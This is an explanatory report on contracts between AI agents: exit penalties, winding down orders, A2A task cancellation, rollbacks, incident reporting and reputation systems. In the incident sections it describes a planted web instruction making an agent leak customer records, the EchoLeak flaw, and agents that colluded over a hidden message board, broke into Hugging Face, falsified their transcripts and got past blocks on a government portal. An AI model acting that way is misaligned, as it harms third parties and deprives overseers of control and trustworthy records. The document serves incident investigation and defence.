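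The general rule is to set the penalty at what the other side would lose. If *n* batches remain, each worth *v* to the retailer and priced at *p*, the penalty should be *n*(*v* − *p*). A supplier whose cost per batch is *c* loses *n*(*c* − *p*) by finishing, so it will leave only if *c* is greater than *v*, and nobody needs to verify its cost. In this case the rule gives $40 for each remaining batch, the same as the bond in the agreement, so the bond can also serve as the exit price. The penalty has to fall as batches arrive. If it stayed at $240, a supplier leaving after batch nine would owe six times what the retailer would lose.

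The retailer's loss also depends on its alternatives. If another firm would deliver the same labels for $100, losing the supplier costs the retailer only $20 a batch, and the right penalty for six batches is $120.

*Automating the Dispute Resolution in Task Dependency Network* (2013) argues for fixing such sums in advance, because otherwise software agents cannot work out when to keep a commitment. Where the remedy depends on the victim's loss, the paper suggests that the potential victim announce how much it would lose. That gives the retailer a reason to exaggerate. If it claimed that each batch was worth $160, the penalty for six would be $480, and the supplier would still finish at a cost of $150. The supplier can protect itself by asking for a higher price at the start in return for a higher penalty.

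The firms can sometimes negotiate a way around a badly chosen penalty. A supplier facing the $400 penalty could offer between $240 and $300 for a mutual release, and both firms would gain. If the cost is $95 and the penalty is $50, they could renegotiate the price instead.

*Designing Electronic Markets for Defeasible-based Contractual Agents* (2013) raises two practical objections to exit penalties. The clause may not cover what happens, in which case someone still has to calculate a remedy. A party may also have legal grounds for refusing to pay. Common-law courts can strike down a sum out of proportion to the loss, so $400 would be harder to defend than $240. But if software has already paid the sum out of a bond, the supplier would have to sue to recover it.

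The right to leave should cover only work the supplier has not yet delivered. If the retailer could leave for $30 after receiving batch ten, it would avoid an $80 bill. Sajja and Zimmermann point out that the supplier cannot punish a breach this late by stopping work, because it has nothing left to withhold. They add that the threat of losing the deal does not deter a small enough breach either, because the supplier would have accepted the contract even if it had foreseen the breach.

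### Winding down the agreement

Suppose the supplier decides to leave after batch four, when it has already spent $100 of the $130 that batch five will cost. The two firms could wind down the order as follows:

1. The supplier's agent sends a signed notice that names the agreement, the clause it relies on, the batches affected and the time the exit takes effect. The retailer's agent signs a receipt, and both agents alert a person.
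2. Both sides stop new work. The supplier starts no more batches and tells any subcontractor to pause, and the retailer sends no more product records.
3. The supplier finishes or hands over work in progress. Completing batch five costs another $30, earns $80 and reduces the exit penalty by $40, so it should finish. Otherwise, it should hand over the partial labels and any notes on difficult products.
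4. The firms settle the escrow, which still holds $480. Once the retailer accepts batch five, the supplier gets $80 and the retailer gets $400 back. If the supplier deposited a $400 bond, $200 goes to the retailer for the five missing batches and the supplier gets the rest.
5. Each firm revokes credentials and delegated permissions. The retailer ends the supplier's access to its file store and its own agent's authority to spend on this order. The supplier cancels any access that it passed on to others.
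6. The supplier returns or deletes the retailer's data, including copies in its agent's memory. It keeps only what a dispute might require, until the time for raising one has passed.
7. The supplier tells every subcontracted agent that the agreement has ended, and collects signed confirmations that each has stopped work and deleted its copies.
8. Both firms sign a closing record with the reason for ending, the final payments, any duties that continue, an address for later complaints and the hash of the last log entry.

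If the firms disagree about batch five, only $120 is in dispute, which is the batch's price plus its share of the bond. They can release everything else immediately.

The order of the steps matters. If the retailer revoked access first, the supplier could not upload batch five, and if the supplier deleted its files first, it might destroy the evidence it needed to get paid. If an agent has been hijacked, however, revoking its access is more urgent than finishing the work.

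Deletion is the hardest step to verify. The supplier can sign a statement that it has deleted the records, but the retailer can't search the supplier's systems to check. If the supplier has trained a model on the records, deleting the files won't remove what the model learned from them. Chan and colleagues list a protocol for forgetting confidential information after an interaction as an example of agent infrastructure, but they don't explain how it would work.

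### Cancelling a task with A2A

Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google introduced in 2025, lets one agent give another a task and follow its progress. It has a command for cancelling a task, but that command handles only a small part of ending an agreement.

Under the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, the retailer's agent sends a Cancel Task request, and the supplier's server tries to stop the task and returns its updated state. The specification does not guarantee success, because the task may already be over or the server may not support cancellation at that stage. Sending the request twice has the same effect as sending it once, so the retailer's agent can safely retry after a lost connection.

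Even a reply of "canceled" may not mean that work has stopped. *Cancel Agent Task*, from Agno, which makes software for running agents, explains that this status acknowledges an intention to cancel and does not prove that an active worker has stopped. Implementations may also respond differently when the task is already over. The specification provides an error for this case, but Redpanda's *rpk ai agent a2a task cancel*, the manual page for another tool, says the command returns the task's final state unchanged. The retailer's software should handle both responses.

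A "not found" error is even less informative, because it can mean that the server cancelled the task and then deleted it, that the task never existed, or that the retailer has no permission to see it. So the retailer's agent should save the task's history and any partial results before it cancels.

According to Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, the request contains the task's ID, an optional routing field and optional free-form metadata, but no dedicated field for the reason, the exit penalty or what happens to half-finished work. A supplier's agent can mark the task "rejected", even after starting it, if it decides that it can't or won't continue. A2A sets no penalty for that either. The retailer could put the legal notice in an ordinary A2A message, but the specification warns against relying on messages for critical information, because the agent that receives the task decides which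 ones to keep in its history.

A cancelled task cannot be restarted under the A2A Project's *Life of a Task*, so correcting a mistaken cancellation requires a new task that refers to the old one. The firms would then have to confirm that the old price, escrow and acceptance criteria apply to the new task.

A2A also doesn't let the retailer see inside the supplier's agent. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry group for open agent standards, describes the other agent as opaque because its tools, memory and internal plan stay hidden. The retailer could see "canceled" while a subcontractor was still labelling products and adding to the bill. The two firms could partly fill these gaps with an A2A extension that sets a fixed metadata format for the exit terms and the closing record, but both agents would have to support it.

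### Which actions an agent can undo

Ending the agreement stops future work but does not undo past actions. The firms can reverse some of these actions, which puts the system back as it was. They can only offset others by taking a new action, which database engineers call a *compensating transaction*. In a refund, for example, the original payment stays on the record and a second payment cancels its effect.

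| Action | Can the firms undo it? | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's agent overwrites the retailer's category list | Reverse it, if a saved copy exists | Restore the list |
| The retailer's agent reserves computing time but has not confirmed | Reverse it | Let the reservation lapse |
| The escrow pays $80 for a faulty batch | Offset it | Refund the $80 |
| Wrong labels cause customers to buy the wrong product | Offset part of it | Correct the labels, accept returns and pay for postage |
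| The supplier's agent reveals its $70 minimum price | Neither | Change the strategy for the next deal |
| A warehouse robot injures someone | Neither | Pay compensation and prevent a repeat |

Chan and colleagues describe several uses for rollbacks. A user could reverse a payment that a faulty or hijacked agent made. The administrator of a messaging system could withdraw a message that was spreading malicious instructions from agent to agent. They cite existing software by Patil and colleagues (2024) that can undo a language model's actions by restoring a saved state, but they give no figures on how well it works.

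A saved state helps only with systems that the user controls, and restoring it can erase good changes along with bad ones. Suppose the retailer's agent imports faulty labels from batch five, pays $80 for them, and orders 50 camping stoves because the labels make it look as if the shop has none. Meanwhile, staff update prices in the same catalogue. Restoring the catalogue to its state before the import would remove the faulty labels, but it would also remove the new prices, and it would not reverse the payment or cancel the stove order.

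Compensating transactions deal with each action separately, usually starting with the latest. The agent first cancels the stoves, perhaps for a $25 fee, then claims back the $80, and finally corrects only the labels from batch five. Any of these steps can fail. If the stoves have already left the warehouse, the agent must arrange a return instead. If its connection drops after it requests the refund, it must be able to repeat the request without collecting $80 twice, so each request needs its own ID.

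Planning how to undo an action is much easier before the agent acts. For each type of action, the retailer could record how to undo it, what that costs and the deadline for doing so. If an action can't be undone, or is expensive to undo, the software can ask a person to approve it first.

The other side may resist rollbacks. Chan and colleagues note that merchants would find it harder to predict demand if customers' agents could undo orders freely. Rollbacks also create *moral hazard*, where people take less care because someone else bears the cost of their mistakes. Developers might spend less on oversight, and users might stop watching their agents. Chan and colleagues suggest offering rollbacks only to users who pay an insurance premium or part of the cost of each reversal. If the retailer had to pay the first $20 of each reversal, it would have a reason to fix a faulty purchasing agent.

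### What can outlast the agreement

**Permissions.** The retailer's agent has a mandate to spend up to $1,000 within 14 days. If the order ended on day four, after $320 of purchases, the agent or anyone who hijacked it could still spend the remaining $680 over the next ten days unless someone revoked the mandate. Revocation works only if the companies that receive a mandate check whether it is still valid. Short expiry times are safer because a permission that needs daily renewal expires even if nobody remembers to revoke it.

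**A new agent may not know about duties that remain from an earlier agreement.** Suppose the supplier replaces its agent after batch ten, while it still has to correct errors for 30 days and keep the product records confidential. The new agent starts with an empty memory, so it might refuse a valid request for corrections or reuse the records for another customer. The supplier still has these duties, so its software should give every new agent the list of open commitments from the log before the agent can send messages or use data. The supplier should also send the retailer a signed notice with the new agent's public key and revoke the old key.

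**Cancellations that affect other contracts.** Suppose the retailer has promised the labelled catalogue to an online marketplace and will owe it $500 if the catalogue is incomplete. If each batch costs the supplier $130, it still saves $60 by paying the $240 penalty and leaving. But the retailer loses $500 more than if the supplier had finished, so the two firms together are $440 worse off. The penalty was far too low because it covered the retailer's loss on the labels but not the $500 owed to the marketplace. The retailer should have disclosed the larger loss at the start and negotiated a higher penalty or a longer notice period.

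Cancellations can also spread to subcontractors. If the supplier's agent automatically cancels its subcontracts when the retailer cancels the order, and the subcontractors' agents do the same, one mistaken message could end a chain of contracts before anyone notices. Restoring the contracts could be expensive, because each firm would have to agree to new terms and some might already have sold their capacity to other customers.

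A better default is for each agent to pause dependent work for a fixed time, such as an hour, and alert its principal before it cancels anything further down the chain. During the pause, the firms may be able to save part of the chain. For example, if the supplier is leaving but its subcontractor is willing to continue, the retailer could take over the subcontract, provided the contracts allow it.

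## Reporting incidents that involve many agents

A dispute procedure helps only the parties to an agreement, and only once one of them notices a problem. Suppose the labelling supplier's agent looks up unusual products on a public website where someone has planted an instruction. The instruction makes the agent send a stranger a copy of the retailer's product records, which include reviews with customers' names. All ten batches still arrive on time and pass their tests, so the escrow pays out.

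The people named in the reviews have no agreement with either firm, so they have no standing to bring a dispute. If the supplier's software blocks the transfer, nobody has broken a contract, but the same page may catch the next agent that visits. Nobody sees the whole event, because the retailer sees only good labels, the supplier sees only an ordinary web search, and the website's owner sees only one more visitor.

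### What an incident channel needs

Chan and colleagues argue that agents need a reporting system with three parts: a way for agents and people to collect and file reports, a way to filter out spurious ones, and a way to analyse and act on the rest at scale. When they wrote in January 2025, reporting programmes for AI took reports only from people. Some civil society groups accepted a broad range of incidents, but no mechanism committed governments or companies to respond.

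Agents could be useful witnesses because each company monitors only its own systems and can't see what its agent's messages do to another company's agent. If someone runs an agent on their own computer, there may be no outside company monitoring it, so the agents it deals with may be the only source of information.

As with disputes, agents could flood the service with false or mistaken reports. Suppose a reporting service receives 1,000 reports a day, of which 20 are genuine. A filter that keeps 90% of the genuine reports and 5% of the others would discard two genuine reports and pass on the other 18, along with 49 spurious ones. If three witnesses report the same genuine event, the chance that the filter discards all three reports is 0.1%. This assumes that the filter's mistakes are independent, which is unlikely if the witnesses are three instances of one agent.

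A filing fee would discourage witnesses, who don't gain money by reporting. Chan and colleagues suggest tying reports to verified identities instead. The service could then limit how many reports each principal files and ignore principals who repeatedly fabricate them. The accused agent's identity matters too, because investigators may be unable to follow up a report about an anonymous agent.

### What a report should contain

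Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods that aviation and other industries use to trace accidents to a chain of causes. They divide the causes into three groups:

| Group | What it covers | Leaked product records |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the software around the model | The supplier's software does not screen web pages for hidden instructions |
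| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available | The web page contains a planted instruction, and the agent can send files to any address |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly | The agent treats the instruction as part of its job |

"Cognitive" here describes errors in the agent's behavior, without implying a human-like mind. The possible remedies differ by group. The supplier can screen web pages, restrict where its agent sends files, or ask the developer to train the model to ignore such instructions.

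Public information is rarely enough to choose between these causes. In 2025, researchers found that a malicious email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant reveal confidential data, a flaw they named EchoLeak. Microsoft fixed it, but Ezell and colleagues could not tell from the public advisories whether Copilot had mistaken the hidden instruction for a user's request or had recognised it as malicious and obeyed anyway. To find out, investigators would need the activity logs and the model's written reasoning, although that reasoning is imperfect evidence.

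Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Predictable Paths*, draw on 23 experts to list what a report on an attacked agent should add. Reporting schemes for ordinary AI systems can often describe one input and one output. An agent's failure may develop over many steps, with several agents involved, and each component may work as designed while the combination fails. The next table combines the two papers' lists:

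| Information | In the report | Kept for investigators |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | Redacted extracts from the log | Complete inputs, outputs, reasoning and actions, with times |
| System | Exact model and system version; links to public documentation | Change logs, training records and a way to rerun the model |
| Tools | Names, versions and what each tool can do | Every call, reply and error |
| Memory and outside data | Sources and their versions | Everything the agent read or changed |
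| Authority | Who started the task; how freely the agent could act, and how freely it did | The full chain of delegation and the identity behind each tool call |
| Other agents | Which agents took part and their roles | All messages between them |

The first three rows follow the division that Ezell and colleagues recommend. Pustozerova and colleagues do not specify how much of the additional information they list a report should disclose, so the division in the last three rows is only a suggestion. Their list also includes the tokens that agents use to log in. A report should identify each token by a fingerprint, since a working token would let any reader log in as the agent.

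A reporter should also mark what it saw directly and what it inferred, and state whether the event is still going on.

Investigators can use these records only if someone has kept them. Ezell and colleagues noted in 2025 that Anthropic normally stored inputs and outputs for 30 days, and for up to two years if it detected a policy violation. Some approved customers could arrange for the company to keep nothing. Ezell and colleagues recommend that companies set a default storage period, extend it once an investigation starts, and keep records longer for agents that handle money or other sensitive tasks.

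### How reports can leak or mislead

A detailed report can cause a second incident. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone could attack a company just to force it to file a report that reveals trade secrets. An attacker who knows the reporting rules could also design an attack that leaves no trace in the required fields, and a compromised agent could alter its own logs. If an agent files or analyses reports, instructions hidden in one report could make the agent reveal other reports.

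Publishing only totals can still reveal information about individual companies. If a service reports five leaks among labelling firms in one month, and one firm filed four of those reports itself, that firm knows there was exactly one other. Pustozerova and colleagues propose replacing free text with broad categories that each contain enough reports to hide any single company, and possibly adding random noise to the totals.

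Broad categories also hide causes. Ezell and colleagues cite two crashes involving the same self-driving vehicle, one after unexpected braking and the other after it misread a stop sign. A database that recorded both as "collision" would omit the difference in cause, which engineers need to know. The service should therefore keep a detailed version of each report for investigators, publish a coarser one, and decide separately what each audience may see.

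### Public databases, developers and regulators

| Where the report goes | What the recipient knows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Public database | News articles and voluntary submissions | Usually can't establish the cause |
| Developer or operator | Its own logs, models and tools | Outsiders can't check its conclusions |
| Regulator | Whatever the law lets it demand | May lack technical staff; covers only some incidents |

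A non-profit runs the AI Incident Database, which collects reports about the same event under one entry. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that also relies on news reports. The monitor separates *incidents*, which led to harm, from *hazards*, which plausibly could have. Harm means injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment.

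That definition leaves out some events that matter for agreements between agents. OECD's *Global Outage Disrupts OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex Services* (2026) concludes that the outage did not cause harm as the framework defines it, though the entry has an AI-generated summary and a notice that it does not represent the organisation's official views. But the same outage could make hundreds of suppliers' agents miss their deadlines on one day, and a buyer's agent would need to know that before it declared a breach.

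Reports to a developer can lead to the best evidence. A user who complains to OpenAI can attach a conversation's ID, which lets staff find the full log. The company then decides whether to tell anyone else about the incident. In 2026, OpenAI's agents filled a German wiki with content, and OpenAI discussed this publicly only after Reuters reported it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. SiliconANGLE reports that OpenAI had treated the Hugging Face break-in, described below, as a security incident. It had treated the wiki activity as another example of *misalignment*, or unintended behaviour by a model, a subject it had already covered in research. OpenAI now accepts that the industry needs a standard for reporting such behaviour.

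The EU AI Act contains two reporting duties and a related duty to keep logs:

| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office (Article 55) | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones | Since 2 August 2025 |
| Report serious incidents to national authorities, or in some cases the AI Office (Article 73) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Since 2 August 2026 |
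| Keep logs for at least six months | Providers and users of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery |

The later dates come from a 2026 amendment that delayed most requirements for high-risk systems, so the duty to report took effect at least 16 months before the duty to keep the logs that would show what happened. Pustozerova and colleagues add that the logging rules do not specify fields for tool calls, changes to memory or delegation. Six months of logs may also be too little if an attacker corrupts an agent's memory gradually.

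Article 73 applies only if an incident causes serious harm, so a company need not report a hijacked agent that it stops in time. The article also covers only high-risk systems, and labelling product records would not normally count as high-risk, though data-protection law might require a report about the leaked names. The code of practice that supports Article 55 sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, but The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the German wiki incident fits neither category well.

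### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' cybersecurity skills when agents that were supposed to work separately began exchanging messages. Some then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives most of the dates:

| Date | What each company knew |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission |
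| 5 July | OpenAI opened a security incident after an outage; its repairs cleared the message board |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new board, unknown to the security team |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible |
| 19 July | An alert at OpenAI flagged unusual activity |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected that activity to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement |

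The leaders who handled the 5 July incident did not know about the message board, so they treated the outage without addressing its cause. This was one of several warning signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A shared incident record might have connected the May observation to the July outage. The repairs also show why staff should copy the evidence before they rebuild a system.

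Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, by contrast, reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but could not identify the model behind them. It told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and waited five days for an answer. Chan and colleagues propose agent IDs to link one agent's actions across several companies. But an agent that evades its controls could leave out its ID, so the operator's network should attach the ID to outgoing traffic.

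OpenAI let two employees of METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigate at its offices for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The investigators matched the messages to about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and reasoning. They ran into several problems with the records:

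**Missing transcripts.** OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion, so they revealed little about agents that did something else. After METR pointed out the limits, OpenAI provided a broader set of 1,196, some of which were also in the first set. METR checked a random sample of 100 messages against the transcripts and estimated that the transcripts covered slightly more than 90% of activity on the board.

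**Missing times and unclear names.** The transcripts did not record when each action took place, so METR estimated the times and checked its method against 20 exact times. The investigators thought a recurring word in the messages referred to a project phase, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. In the two reports published on 26 August, METR calls a research model "HPIM" and OpenAI calls what is evidently the same model "IM1", so a database that matched reports by model name would count it as two models.

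**False entries.** Agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts, so that the record showed a different command from the one they ran. All the cases METR found were small tests. It found no successful deletion of messages but could not rule it out, because agents had gained control of relevant systems before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. Even a hash chain can't expose an entry that was false from the start, so the software that writes the log has to be protected from tampering by the agents.

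**Unreliable analysis.** The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so METR had AI agents analyze them, using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. These agents once overlooked a large amount of data, and they tended to accept the reasoning of the agents they were studying. METR's agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack. METR checked samples by hand but expects that some errors remain.

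At least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part, according to the LessWrong forum's copy of the report *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*. An incident channel would give such an agent somewhere to send a warning.

### The Australian government portal

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines entered a non-public part of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. According to the entry on the AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* page, the agent got past repeated blocks, opened non-public files and wrote files to an internal server. It did not reach any personal medical records.

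OpenAI learned of this in August, while reviewing earlier training and tests because of the Hugging Face incident. It told the government on 10 September in an email to a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). That was 84 days after the event and 10 to 40 days after OpenAI found out. If either side had kept logs for only 30 days, its logs of the event would have been gone before the government was told.

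Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the delay occurred because the company wanted to understand more of the facts first, as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. Kwon also agreed that the breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. Victims may not know about a breach, which is a serious weakness of any system that relies on them to report. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, Kwon adds that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts. OpenAI now promises to notify affected parties before it fully understands what happened, and says it told the state of New South Wales about a later case within 48 hours.

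Information Age reports that, in its search for other cases, OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide and is reviewing about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than $500,000 a day. The review goes back about eleven months, to November 2025, so logs kept only for the EU's six-month minimum would not have covered the whole period.

### A triage procedure

The two cases suggest what a procedure for sorting reports should include, though neither incident paper sets out a full one. If a reporting service receives 60 reports about labelling firms in one afternoon, including several about the leaked product records, it should ask everyone involved to preserve their logs before it sorts the reports.

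1. **Merge duplicates.** The service groups reports that describe the same event, for example because they contain the same file hash or refer to the same delivery. It counts how many separate companies reported the event, since one retailer's 30 instances may have filed 30 of the reports. It keeps every original, because differences between accounts may turn out to matter.
2. **Link related events.** The service searches for the same agent, model version, operator, tool or website. A shared agent suggests stopping that agent, while a shared website suggests warning everyone who uses it. Old reports belong in the search too, including ones that seemed harmless at the time.
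3. **Rank by severity and spread.** The service considers how much harm each victim suffers, how many there are, and how many there could be before anyone acts. If three suppliers are affected today and the number doubles daily, there will be 96 in five days.
4. **Notify the people affected.** The first notice should go out even if the cause is unknown. It should state what happened and when, whether it is continuing, which logs to keep, and when the next update will come. The sender should use a contact that a person monitors and try another if nobody confirms receipt. The suspected agents should not be able to read the notice.
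5. **Follow up.** One named person checks whether the operator has fixed the problem and whether the fix works. The service reopens the case if a similar event occurs, and tells the original reporters what it found.

Linking reports by model requires some care, because a popular model will appear in many of them by chance. If 60% of labelling firms use one model, it should appear in about 12 of 20 unrelated events. The probability of it appearing in at least 19 by chance is about 1 in 2,000. That result would be a good reason to alert the developer, though the cause might instead be a tool or data source that the firms share.

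The third step could produce a ranking like this:

| Incident | Severity | Spread | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A web page makes visiting agents leak customers' records | Moderate for each victim | Growing | Immediate |
| An agent enters a government's private files | Possibly high | One known victim | Immediate |
| A faulty test wrongly rejects 500 batches | Low for each supplier | One retailer, $40,000 in total | Same day |
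| An agent orders $5,000 of unwanted goods, and the seller cancels the order | Low | Contained | Routine |

### Confidential reports and public accountability

Companies will report less if every admission damages their reputation or helps a rival. EU aviation law addresses this by combining mandatory and voluntary reporting with a "just culture", which protects people who report honest mistakes but not those guilty of gross negligence. Authorities also remove identifying details. Pustozerova and colleagues see this as evidence that a duty to report can coexist with protection for those who report.

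The comparison with aviation has limits. A plane crash is hard to hide, and aviation's protections mainly cover individual employees. In the Australian case, the company responsible held most of the evidence, and the victim might never have noticed. In such a case, confidentiality could protect the company more than the employee who found the problem.

METR's investigation shows how relying on companies to grant access voluntarily can affect what the public learns. OpenAI set the scope and could remove any non-public information, though METR said the report noted every removal that was important to its conclusions. METR also acknowledged that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators had influenced its editing. One reader on LessWrong called for investigators to have access and editorial independence like those of the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates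 plane crashes, and suggested that the law should require this for severe incidents.

METR wants independent investigators to examine whether training caused the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A full investigation could take weeks or months, but a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

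Confidentiality should depend on who needs the information. Investigators can keep reporters' names and raw logs confidential, and near misses can appear only in periodic totals. Victims should always receive prompt notice, because they may need to change passwords or warn their own customers. The operator should also have to publish a summary of any serious incident, and someone else should decide what the summary may leave out.

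## Using past records to choose partners

Before it places its next order, the retailer wants to know how each candidate supplier has treated other buyers. Incident reports may reveal a serious failure, but they contain little about ordinary deliveries. A *reputation score* condenses reports of kept and broken agreements into one number, which a purchasing agent can check before it signs.

### How reports become a score

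A plain percentage would give a supplier with one completed order a perfect 100% and would give a newcomer no score at all. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, use a formula that in effect starts everyone with one good report and one bad one:

score = (good + 1) / (good + bad + 2)

The result estimates the probability that the next deal will go well.

| Supplier | Good reports | Bad reports | Calculation | Score |
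|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established and reliable | 48 | 2 | 49/52 | 0.94 |
| Newcomer | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 0.50 |
| Established and erratic | 100 | 100 | 101/202 | 0.50 |
| Unreliable | 2 | 8 | 3/12 | 0.25 |

The newcomer and the erratic supplier have the same score, even though buyers know a lot about the erratic supplier and nothing about the newcomer. A purchasing agent should therefore see the number of reports next to the score. The unreliable supplier can double its score by registering under a new name.

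A report can be partly good and partly bad. For example, a correct batch that arrives late could count as 0.7 good and 0.3 bad. Jøsang and Ismail also give less weight to reports from reviewers with poor reputations.

### When a score deters breach

If the retailer paid $800 in advance, the supplier would make $500 more by keeping the money than by doing the work. Each later order would earn it $300. If it could expect *N* more orders, and a share *q* of buyers would turn it away because of a bad report, honesty pays when

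300 × *q* × *N* > 500.

If a seller expects four more orders, at least 42% of buyers must check its record and act on it to deter a breach, and no score is enough if the seller expects only one more. In ContractSim, warning agents that a breach could lose them later contracts also sharply reduced breaches.

The calculation assumes that the victim reports honestly and that the bad report stays attached to the supplier. False reports weaken the deterrent because a supplier that expects bad reports however it behaves has less to lose by behaving badly. If the supplier can switch to a new name and win orders as easily as before, the deterrent disappears.

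### The cost of cheap identities

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a market in which anyone can start again under a new name. In each round, players meet in random pairs and choose to cooperate or cheat. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. A player who cheats a cooperative partner gets 2, and the partner loses 1. Everyone can see what each name has done before. After each round, newcomers replace a fixed share of the players.

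If names are permanent, players can sustain cooperation by cheating only those who misbehaved in the previous round. This fails when new names are free, because a cheat can return as a newcomer. The players could all threaten to stop cooperating for good after any cheating, but then one mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation for everyone.

A sturdier arrangement makes newcomers "pay their dues". Veterans sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to cooperate anyway and become veterans in the next round. Changing names then means paying again. If a share *α* of players leaves each round, the average payoff is

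1 − *α* / (2 − *α*).

When 10% leave, that comes to about 0.95, compared with 1 for full cooperation. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does noticeably better, so some mistreatment of honest newcomers is unavoidable while new names are free.

In real markets, newcomers accept worse terms until they are established. They charge less, wait longer for delivery or do their part of a deal before the other side does. A new labelling firm might have to accept $70 a batch instead of $80, which would cost it $100 over ten batches.

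An entry fee makes the dues explicit. To stop a supplier from repeatedly taking $800 in advance and returning under a new name, the fee would have to exceed $500. An honest firm that expected only one order would stay out, because it would earn only $300 from that order. Yet the fee would not deter a cheat that could gain $5,000 by collecting for ten orders at once. Friedman and Resnick find the same problem when players differ in wealth, since a fee can exclude the poorest and still fail to deter the richest.

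A bond costs honest firms less than a fee because they get it back, but unlike a fee, it requires someone to decide whether a firm was at fault. The firm's bond covers its conduct in general, while a buyer stakes a separate bond to challenge a single delivery.

Friedman and Resnick also propose identifiers that each person can obtain only once per market. An intermediary checks the applicant's identity, then signs a pseudonym without seeing it, so even the intermediary can't link the pseudonym to the applicant. Buyers can distrust anyone who trades without such an identifier. For agents, this would mean issuing one identifier to each company, however many instances it runs.

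| Remedy | Cost to an honest newcomer | How a cheat could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Low trust at first | Lower prices or worse terms | Behave well for a while, then commit one large fraud |
| Entry fee | The fee | Cheat on enough orders to cover it |
| Bond | Money tied up while it trades | Take orders worth more than the bond |
| One identity per legal person | Identity checks | Trade through another company |

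### ERC-8004

De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025), in *ERC-8004*, proposed three public registries to help agents choose partners they have never dealt with. The registries run on Ethereum and compatible blockchains:

| Registry | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Identity | A numbered token for each agent, which points to a file describing its services and how to reach it |
| Reputation | Feedback from clients, with optional labels and links to evidence |
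| Validation | Results of independent checks, for example from someone who re-ran the job |

Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, a later draft, lets an owner transfer an agent's token to someone else, so an owner could sell a good record along with the name. That draft limited scores to between 0 and 100 and accepted feedback only from clients the rated agent had authorised beforehand. An agent that planned to cheat could have withheld authorisation.

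Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* that the version in use has neither restriction. They studied it on three blockchains from its launch in early 2026 until 13 May. It accepts almost any number from anyone except the agent's registered owner or operator, and an owner can get round that exception by opening a new account. They found no working Validation Registry on any of the three main networks.

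| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Records that cite neither a payment nor a task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
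| Typical cost of lifting an agent's average above 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

The flagged reviewers are suspected of a *Sybil attack*, in which one party poses as many. Xiong and colleagues flagged accounts whose first money came from a common source. This evidence is circumstantial, since unrelated reviewers can share a source of funds. But the pattern of reviews supports the suspicion, because the largest groups went through long lists of agents, giving each the same scores and labels.

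Among agents that also had unflagged reviews, flagged feedback had raised the typical agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Xiong and colleagues did not establish whether anyone lost money by relying on these scores.

The registry's built-in summary is a plain average, so one extreme number can overwhelm any number of honest reviews. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 records averaging 99.9, and a single review of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero. Even if ratings were capped at 100, one extra top rating would typically lift an agent above 90.

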